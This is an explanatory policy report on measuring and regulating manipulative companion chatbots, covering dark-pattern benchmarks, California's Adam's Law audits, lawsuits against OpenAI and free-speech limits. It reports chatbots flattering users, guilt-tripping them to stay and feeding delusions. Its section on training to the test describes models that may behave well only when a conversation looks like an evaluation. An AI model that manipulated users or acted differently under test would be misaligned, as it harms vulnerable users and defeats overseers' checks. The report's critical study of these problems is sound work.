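A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with rules for scoring the answers, so that anyone can compare models. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) was an early benchmark for dark patterns in language models. Later benchmarks are narrower. *Spiral-Bench* (Paech, 2025) tests for flattery that feeds delusions, *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) for companionship behaviour, and *HumaneBench* (Building Humane Technology, 2025) for respect for users' wellbeing. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Google DeepMind, 2026) also measures effects on people.

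| Benchmark | What it scores | Who or what judges | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DarkBench* | Replies to 660 single prompts, covering six patterns | Three language models | Dark patterns in 48% of replies on average, and in 30% to 61% depending on the model |
| *Spiral-Bench* | Simulated conversations of 20 turns with a suggestible user | A language model | Large differences between models |
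| *INTIMA* | Replies to 368 prompts about emotional and companionship needs | A language model | Every model encouraged companionship more often than it set boundaries |
| *HumaneBench* | Replies to 800 scenarios, under different instructions | Three language models | About two-thirds of models turned harmful when told to disregard wellbeing |
| Google DeepMind's study | Manipulative tactics, and changes in people's beliefs and actions | A language model for tactics; 10,101 participants for effects | Using tactics more often did not consistently make a model more successful |

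Most of the models in the first four tests date from 2024 or 2025, so the scores are more useful for judging the tests than for choosing a chatbot today.

*DarkBench*'s average combines very different problems. The most common, at 79%, was "sneaking", in which a model changes the meaning of a text it has been asked to rewrite or summarise. Sycophancy was the least common, at 13%. That is low compared with the findings of Cheng and colleagues, but *DarkBench* mainly tests whether a model endorses a dubious belief, not whether it takes the user's side in a quarrel. A regulator that set a maximum "sycophancy score" would have to specify which of these behaviours it covered.

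The prompts also affect the score. *DarkBench* tests for what it calls user retention with messages from people who want the chatbot to be their friend. A high score shows how a model treats such people, but not how often an ordinary user will encounter the behaviour. The judges are another source of doubt, because *DarkBench* used models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to judge models from the same three companies. Humans should check a sample of the judges' labels, as with any automated judge.

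*HumaneBench*'s result is a good reason to test finished products as well as models. An operator's instructions can make a well-behaved model harmful, so a developer's good score does not show that every app built on its model is safe.

Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues checked with 1,101 participants whether their test's scores predict effects on people. The behaviours it counted predicted how humanlike people thought the chatbot was, but seeing a chatbot as humanlike is not a harm in itself. Google DeepMind's result is less encouraging, because it concerns actual changes in beliefs and behaviour. Google's study also found that results differed between health, finance and public policy, and between the United States, Britain and India.

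Counting manipulative replies can also mislead because some tactics work much better than others. A chatbot could halve its number of manipulative replies and still keep users chatting for longer by switching to the fear-of-missing-out hook, the most effective tactic in De Freitas's experiment. A benchmark should therefore give more weight to tactics that experiments have shown to work, and a bad score should prompt the regulator to investigate the product's effects.

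### What California will require

California's Adam's Law, which covers companion chatbots that children can use, legally requires some of this testing. Under the text published by CalMatters (2026), from 1 July 2027 a company must complete a written risk assessment before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. The assessment must summarise the company's tests for each type of harm the law covers and cite the public benchmarks and research the company consulted. If the company relied only on public benchmarks, it must explain why it ran no other tests. In all cases, the company must also take reasonable measures against the risks it finds and document those measures.

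Psychological harm counts only if it is severe and reasonably foreseeable, so a test that found slightly longer goodbyes would not show a covered harm. But the law separately requires reasonable measures against 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour, including discouraging breaks, disproportionate flattery and encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. A company can test for these behaviours without waiting for evidence that a child has been harmed.

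Larger companies must also pay for an independent audit.

| Question | Answer in the law |
|---|---|
| Which companies? | Those that let children use a companion chatbot; until 2032, only those with gross revenue of at least $500 million in the previous year |
| When? | By 1 January 2029, or before a chatbot's first release if that is later; then every two years, and before any substantial modification that the company's own assessment shows to be riskier |
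| Who audits? | An independent outside auditor |
| Against what standard? | Whether the company has adopted policies and practices that comply with the law, and followed them |
| What does the attorney general see? | A summary by the company within 30 business days; the full report only on request and "for cause", with some redactions |
| What does the public see? | A high-level summary on the company's website within 90 days |

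The revenue threshold probably exempts most specialist companion apps from audits for several years, although the companies that run them must still assess their own apps' risks. The state doesn't know how many companies the law covers. A California Legislature analysis cites an estimate of more than 100 companion apps in use worldwide, and Brigham and colleagues found 489 in two app stores.

The audit standard is also quite weak. The audit assesses "internal controls, processes, and systems", and the auditor must document how the company tested its safeguards, but the law does not require the auditor to hold any conversations with the chatbot. An audit could therefore confirm that a company has a sensible procedure for testing how its chatbot responds to goodbyes without finding out how often the chatbot pleads with users to stay. The consultant Brinsa (2026), in *California Made Chatbot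 Safety Auditable*, praises the law for focusing on whether the running product behaves well. That is a fair description of the company's duties but a less accurate one of the audit.

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, use a similar definition of an audit. SB 813 also sets criteria for designating independent AI verification organisations. OpenAI supported both laws, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because national and international standards are still developing and it feared California would create a separate regime. Common standards would be cheaper for companies, but California would have had to wait for them.

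The final text of Adam's Law dropped several provisions that had made earlier versions more open. Auditors would have sent their reports directly to the attorney general, who would have published an annual report on them. The attorney general would also have written rules for how auditors should assess compliance, and set up a process for qualified researchers.

These omissions go against the advice of JCOTS, which wants legislation to require transparency so that independent researchers and the public can oversee chatbots. It found a lack of independent safety testing and incident reporting, and points to social media, where voluntary commitments largely failed and missing data delayed action. California will collect a good deal of evidence about chatbots, but most of it will stay with the companies.

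### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

An auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy in a large field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

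Emotional pressure is harder to measure than chimney smoke, so chatbot auditors would have even more room to judge companies favourably. A regulator could copy all three parts of the remedy by charging companies a fee, assigning the auditors itself and repeating a sample of their tests.

California has chosen to register auditors and restrict their conflicts of interest. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors may not audit a company if they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and they may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit, but this ban does not appear in the summary of the final law.

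The state has until 1 January 2029 to set up the register, and unregistered auditors may work until then. The first audits of existing chatbots are due by the same day, so unregistered auditors could carry out many of them before the detailed independence rules apply.

### Training to the test

A company that knows the test questions can train its chatbot to answer them well. A chatbot trained on thousands of examples of users saying goodbye might learn to let people leave however they phrase it, which is what the regulator wants. But it might instead learn to behave well only in conversations that resemble the test.

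A company might also submit a different product for testing from the one it releases. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model tuned for conversation in a public ranking based on users' votes, but released a different version for download. In a more serious case, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised emissions tests and cut pollution while they lasted. A language model may similarly detect signs that a conversation is artificial, even if nobody designed it to.

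Public benchmarks are still useful because researchers and journalists can use them without a company's permission. The 37 patterns that Joshi and colleagues describe could supply the categories for a broader benchmark. But a regulator should also keep a second set of test conversations secret, change it regularly and run it through ordinary accounts. If a chatbot does much better on the public test than on the secret one, the company has probably trained it too narrowly.

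### Chat logs and privacy

Real conversations are the best evidence of how a chatbot treats long-term users, but they are also the most sensitive, because users did not expect an official to read what they confided. Removing names is not enough to protect their privacy, since someone who describes her job, her divorce and her son's illness may be easy to identify.

A regulator can often test for manipulation without reading users' conversations. It could define a guilt trip, have the company run a classifier over a random sample of conversations in which users say goodbye, and receive only the counts. It would check the classifier on artificial conversations with known answers. The company could still tamper with the sample, so an independent auditor should watch how the company draws it. If someone needs to read real conversations, they could do so in a secure room at the company or use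 conversations donated by users. Donors may differ from other users, so their conversations are better for understanding a problem than for measuring how common it is.

### Reports of harm

Tests will never cover every situation, so regulators also need to hear about harm after it happens. From July 2027, Adam's Law requires companies that let children use their companion chatbots to give outsiders a way to report risks to them directly. The attorney general must set up a public complaints system by January 2028. But the law does not require companies to pass on the reports they receive or publish their number, so the attorney general could miss a pattern that a company had noticed.

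SB 243, California's earlier companion chatbot law, requires companies to report each year, from July 2027, how often their chatbots referred users to crisis services. A rise in referrals could mean that more users are in crisis, that the product has more users, or that the company has become better at recognising distress.

Some companies publish figures voluntarily. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI chose the definition and did the counting, so the figure can't be compared with another company's. A regulator could make such figures comparable by setting common definitions and requiring every large company to use them in quarterly reports.

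Companies should report serious cases without waiting for a quarterly report. American drug companies must report serious and unexpected side effects to the Food and Drug Administration within 15 days, whether or not they accept that the drug was responsible. Chatbot companies could have a similar duty when they learn of a death, a suicide attempt or a psychotic episode that followed intensive use. Such reports would not prove that a chatbot caused the harm, but inspectors could use several reports about one product to decide which conversations to test first.

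## Who should enforce the rules, and what could strike them down?

Test results and reports of harm help little unless someone can act on them. In the United States, that could be a state attorney general, an injured user or the FTC. In Europe, it is usually a regulator.

| Enforcer | What it can obtain | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| New York's attorney general, under S9051B | Court orders, damages, refunds, the profits from a violation, and up to $25,000 per violation | Can ask for a preliminary order, even before a violation happens |
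| Users, under California's SB 243 | Court orders, legal fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more | Emergency orders can take days, but damages usually take years |
| The FTC | Orders to change a practice, some refunds, and penalties mainly for breaking an existing order or a specific rule | Often years |
| European regulators | Orders to change or stop a service, and fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover for breaking the AI Act's ban on manipulation | Interim orders can be fast, but fines often take years |

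### One attorney general or thousands of users

New York's penalties could range from trivial to ruinous. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the text of S9051B, does not define a single violation. If every forbidden reply counts as one, a careful company whose chatbot pleaded with users to stay ten times in a million goodbyes would owe at most $250,000. A company whose chatbot did so 10,000 times could owe up to $250 million. A judge can set a lower penalty, but the company cannot know in advance how much lower.

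The law also lets a court order the destruction of "unlawfully obtained data" and any algorithm trained on it. Most of the law's clauses concern what a chatbot says rather than how a company obtains data, so a company would not automatically lose its model because the model flatters people. The order would fit better if, for example, the company had kept identity documents from age checks and trained a model on them.

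Only the attorney general can sue under S9051B, so enforcement depends on one office's budget and priorities. California's SB 243 lets users sue too, so, as Mills notes, they don't have to wait for a regulator. But SB 243 doesn't ban guilt trips, and users must show that they suffered an injury. They can therefore sue mainly over missing notices and crisis procedures.

Courts can act quickly in private suits when the danger is immediate. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT had fuelled her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her. About a week later a judge ordered the company to keep his account locked, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Someone who lost half an hour's sleep because a chatbot pleaded with them to stay would have little chance of such an order, and the damages would be too small to attract a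 lawyer.

Users have the strongest reason to sue when they have lost money or suffered serious injury, so public enforcers are better placed to deal with small harms to very many people. But a law that leaves all enforcement to an attorney general gives users no remedy of their own if that office is too busy to act.

### The FTC and European regulators

The FTC's 2025 inquiry into companion chatbots appears to have led to no public case about emotional pressure. In September 2026 the agency confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). It issued subpoenas in October. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* links them to safety incidents, so they may have little to do with how chatbots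 treat lonely users.

The FTC usually cannot collect a civil penalty for a first violation of Section 5, its general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. In August 2026 it finalised orders under which three marketing firms paid a total of $930,000 over allegations that they falsely claimed to offer an AI-powered "active listening" service (FTC, 2026). Cases under a specific statute can bring in far more. TikTok agreed to pay $400 million over claims that it illegally collected data from children under 13, according to Law360's *TikTok Inks $400M Deal With DOJ To End Kids' Privacy Suit*. Congress could attach similar penalties to a chatbot law.

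The FTC also has a political reason for caution. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) describes the agency's 1978 plan to limit television advertisements for sugary foods during children's programmes. The Washington Post mocked the FTC as a "national nanny", and Congress cut back the agency's powers.

European regulators can impose much larger fines, but they take years to do so. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's owner to stop processing Italian users' data, but it did not fine the company until more than two years later. The European Commission opened a case against the social network X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and took two years to impose its first fine. Many companion apps could launch, change and close in that time, so interim orders may protect current users better than fines do.

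### Eight states against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

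The states say that ChatGPT then abused this trust. Their main accusations, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), are that it reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violent attacks. Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that Arizona also accuses it of encouraging teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discouraging them from telling parents, friends or the authorities.

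Experiments by Cheng and colleagues support the first step of this theory. Participants trusted a flattering chatbot more and were more willing to return to it. But the participants were adults who had brief conversations. The results cannot show why OpenAI designed ChatGPT as it did, or that misplaced trust led to any particular injury.

The states are using their general consumer protection statutes, which let them challenge what OpenAI told the public as well as what ChatGPT told its users. If OpenAI misled people about how well it had tested ChatGPT, a state could probably win on that point without proving that the chatbot caused anyone's death. But a company can correct a misleading safety claim without changing its product, so the states also want courts to order changes to ChatGPT.

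They are following an approach that worked against Meta. A New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in penalties on the company for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children, and in August 2026 a judge added $567 million in further relief. That month, Meta also agreed to settle with nearly every state, in a deal worth up to $18 billion that included stronger safety measures for children. That litigation began in 2023, so even a successful multistate case took about three years.

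OpenAI replies that it has built industry-leading protections for young people, including parental controls and break reminders. It also says that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten of its teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). These figures are reassuring about most teenagers, but an average can hide a small group of very heavy users.

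The incidents in the complaints may all date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. The states doubt that this version is any less dangerous, and Common Sense Media says that some of its protections don't work as intended. No court appears to have ruled on any of the eight suits.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. In September it asked the court to stop the company offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Florida's allegations are unproved. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects the suit to serve as a model for other plaintiffs and to suggest to lawmakers which behaviours they might ban. Forty-two states, led by New York, are separately investigating OpenAI.

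### What the death cases have established

Bloomberg Law's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reports that Google and Character.AI settled several lawsuits in January 2026. Mills counts settlements in five wrongful-death cases, but is wrong to treat them, along with other actions, as establishing "concrete legal liability". A settlement ends a case without a finding, and companies sometimes settle claims they think they could win, to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial. No court appears to have found after a trial that a chatbot caused a user's death.

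The parties dispute causation in the case of Adam Raine, the California teenager whose family says ChatGPT coached him to kill himself. OpenAI answered that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described years of earlier suicidal thoughts, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Both statements could be true even if other replies made things worse. A jury would have to read the whole history and judge what would have happened without the chatbot.

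Early rulings can sound more decisive than they are. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* explains that OpenAI had asked for dismissal because of a parallel case in a state court. The ruling let the suit continue without deciding whether ChatGPT was to blame.

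### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government's power to limit speech. A chatbot has no constitutional rights, but a company may argue that the chatbot's output is the company's own speech, or that users have a right to receive it.

The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit brought by the mother of the 14-year-old Character.AI user who killed himself. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused, writing that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" (quoted by Courthouse News). Most of the claims went ahead, including one under Florida's consumer protection statute, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

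*Garcia* did not decide whether chatbots have free-speech protection, though people often cite it as deciding that they have none. According to an account published by MTSU (Middle Tennessee State University), the judge reached her view on that question only "at this stage", and she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech". The settlement then ended the case before she or an appeals court could decide it. A ruling by one trial judge also does not bind other courts.

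*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech group FIRE, complains that Conway's analysis was cursory and that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* sets out an opposing argument, that a language model's words are not speech because no intention to communicate lies behind them. That argument doesn't account well for the user's interest in receiving information. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a political dispute wants to read the answer, and a government that censored it would be controlling what people can learn, whoever or whatever wrote it. Courts may well protect much of what chatbots write for that reason.

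In a case now before a federal court in Florida, a widow argues that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment as a defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. She says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband.

Even if courts decide that chatbot output is speech, the government can regulate some of it. Judges apply strict scrutiny to most laws that single out speech for its content, and few such laws survive. They are more lenient about laws that regulate commercial speech, such as advertising, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertisements at all. A state could defend a ban on messages like "Upgrade so that we can stay together" as a regulation of commercial speech, because they propose a sale. That defense would be harder to make for "Please don't leave, I need you," which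 mentions no transaction.

### When a design rule restricts words

Legislators often say they are regulating a product's design and not its content, but courts don't always accept this. In December 2025 a federal judge blocked an Arkansas law that barred social media platforms from using designs, algorithms or features they knew could have harmful effects. He concluded that the law prohibited "a substantial amount of protected speech", according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025). A broad duty of care for chatbots could meet the same objection. But a Los Angeles jury has since found Meta and YouTube liable for negligently designing addictive platforms, so claims based on design can succeed in an ordinary injury case.

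The distinction is especially difficult to apply to chatbots because most of what they do is produce words. A legislature can require two buttons of equal size without mentioning what anyone says, but a ban on "I'll miss you" singles out a message. One solution is to require the chatbot to end the conversation when a user says goodbye, apart from a brief acknowledgement and any crisis help. This would rule out both guilt trips and teasers, and a state could defend it as a rule about whether users can leave. China's Article 19 takes roughly this approach.

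New York's bans on opinions and flattery look much more vulnerable in court. They apply whether or not the words harm anyone, and an adult must go through an age check to hear a chatbot's opinion of a novel. In 2025 the Supreme Court allowed Texas to require age checks for pornography, but in 2011 it struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. A chatbot's literary opinions have more in common with the games than with pornography. However, the case law on children is shifting. In June 2026 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit upheld an Ohio law restricting minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis's site Techdirt attacked the ruling as a moral panic.

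Courts could also strike down a law for vagueness. The Constitution requires a law to be clear enough for ordinary people to understand what it forbids, and courts are stricter about this when the law affects speech. S9051B's ban on flattery is easy to challenge because it doesn't define flattery, so two inspectors could disagree about the same compliment. The attorney general could reduce the problem by issuing rules that include examples. The law also has a severability clause, so if a court struck down the ban on flattery, the ban on encouraging self-harm could survive.

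Nobody appears to have challenged a law written specifically for chatbots yet. A suit could come soon, because S9051B's text sets an effective date of 1 January 2027. Companies can also weaken a law before it passes. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to draft state rules that exempt some of their key products.

### Which disclosures can a state require?

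A law that makes a company publish something also affects its speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, by Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), sets out the three standards a court might apply:

- **Strict scrutiny:** the law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually fails.
- **The *Central Hudson* test:** for commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.
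- **The *Zauderer* test:** a required statement that is purely factual and uncontroversial need only be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most laws pass.

Courts disagree about how widely *Zauderer* applies, so the choice of test can decide the case. Elon Musk's xAI has challenged a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a judge refused to block the law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown it was likely to win. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they could help people compare AI models, but he used the stricter *Central Hudson* test and said xAI might still win later. The appeal was pending in June.

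Required warnings have fared worse in court when the science is contested. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe how courts ruled against cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some cooked foods, and for the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about the risk. New York's proposed warning that companion chatbots can foster dependency would be open to the same argument, since existing experiments do not establish how often chatbots foster it.

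Courts are already hearing challenges to similar warnings on social media. A federal judge blocked Colorado's warnings in November 2025, according to NetChoice (2025), the trade group that brought the case. In October 2026, NetChoice challenged California's warnings, including the one that fills most of the screen for 30 seconds (Bilyk, 2026, *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’*). It sued over New York's on 13 November, arguing that the state was turning websites into its mouthpieces (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*).

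A rule requiring chatbots to disclose that they are AI, or that a seller paid for a recommendation, is much easier to defend because the disclosure is short and factual and prevents deception. Requirements to report on risks to children are harder to defend. A federal appeals court blocked an earlier California law partly because it made companies give opinions on what was harmful. The risk assessments in California's Adam's Law could face a similar challenge, though a law could more easily require companies to publish how often their chatbots pleaded with users than to give an opinion on whether pleading is harmful.

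### Could the federal government override the states?

A valid federal law overrides, or "preempts", a conflicting state law. The president cannot preempt state laws by issuing an order. In December 2025 President Trump instead used an order to pressure the states, directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold federal broadband money from some states.

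The order also asked officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI rules. The draft was to spare state laws on child safety and some other subjects, but not laws that protect adults from manipulation. The child safety exception applies only to the proposed legislation, so the task force could still challenge a state law protecting children. Still, the exception suggests that the administration would rather challenge other rules first.

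Six months after the order, Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning. The Justice Department's first legal challenge was to join xAI's suit against Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems. The judge paused enforcement, but Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* explains that both sides had asked for the pause because Colorado might replace the law. The pause therefore doesn't show how a court would treat a chatbot law.

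xAI argued that Colorado was also regulating conduct in other states, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. New York has partly prepared for this objection, since S9051B does not apply when the user is physically outside the state.

Congress could settle the matter, but it has been reluctant to preempt state laws without replacing them with federal rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Another bill, the AI LEAD Act, which senators from both parties introduced in 2025, would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims of chatbot harms sue developers, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*.

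Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that the outgoing Congress has not passed by then. The new Congress is more likely to pass protections for chatbot users, but it will need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. A compromise might combine federal child-safety rules with limits on state laws.

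For users, the most important detail of any compromise would be whether the federal rules set a minimum or a maximum for state protections. New York could keep its stricter law under a federal minimum, but under a maximum, a weak federal notice requirement could replace a state's ban on guilt trips.

### The safest rules and the most exposed

| Rule | Risk in an American court | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
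| No false claims about safety or privacy | Low | Misleading advertising has no protection |
| A notice that the chatbot is an AI, and labels on paid recommendations | Low | Short facts that prevent deception |
| Working exit, deletion and memory controls | Fairly low | They concern how the product functions |
| No guilt trips or distress when a minor says goodbye | Moderate | It restricts words, but narrowly and to protect children |
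| The same ban for adults | Higher | Courts give adults' choices more weight |
| A general duty to avoid harmful design | Uncertain | Courts know the idea of reasonable care, but a judge blocked Arkansas's broad version |
| State-written warnings about dependence | High | Scientists still dispute the size of the risk |
| Bans on opinions and flattery unless the user proves their age | High | They are broad, vague and burdensome for adults |

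The table gives estimates, because no appeals court has ruled on a chatbot law. Based on these estimates, a legislature that wanted only to avoid losing in court would probably choose an AI notice, even though such notices do little for most users. A duty to let people leave when they say goodbye is more likely than most rules to both survive a challenge and protect attached users.
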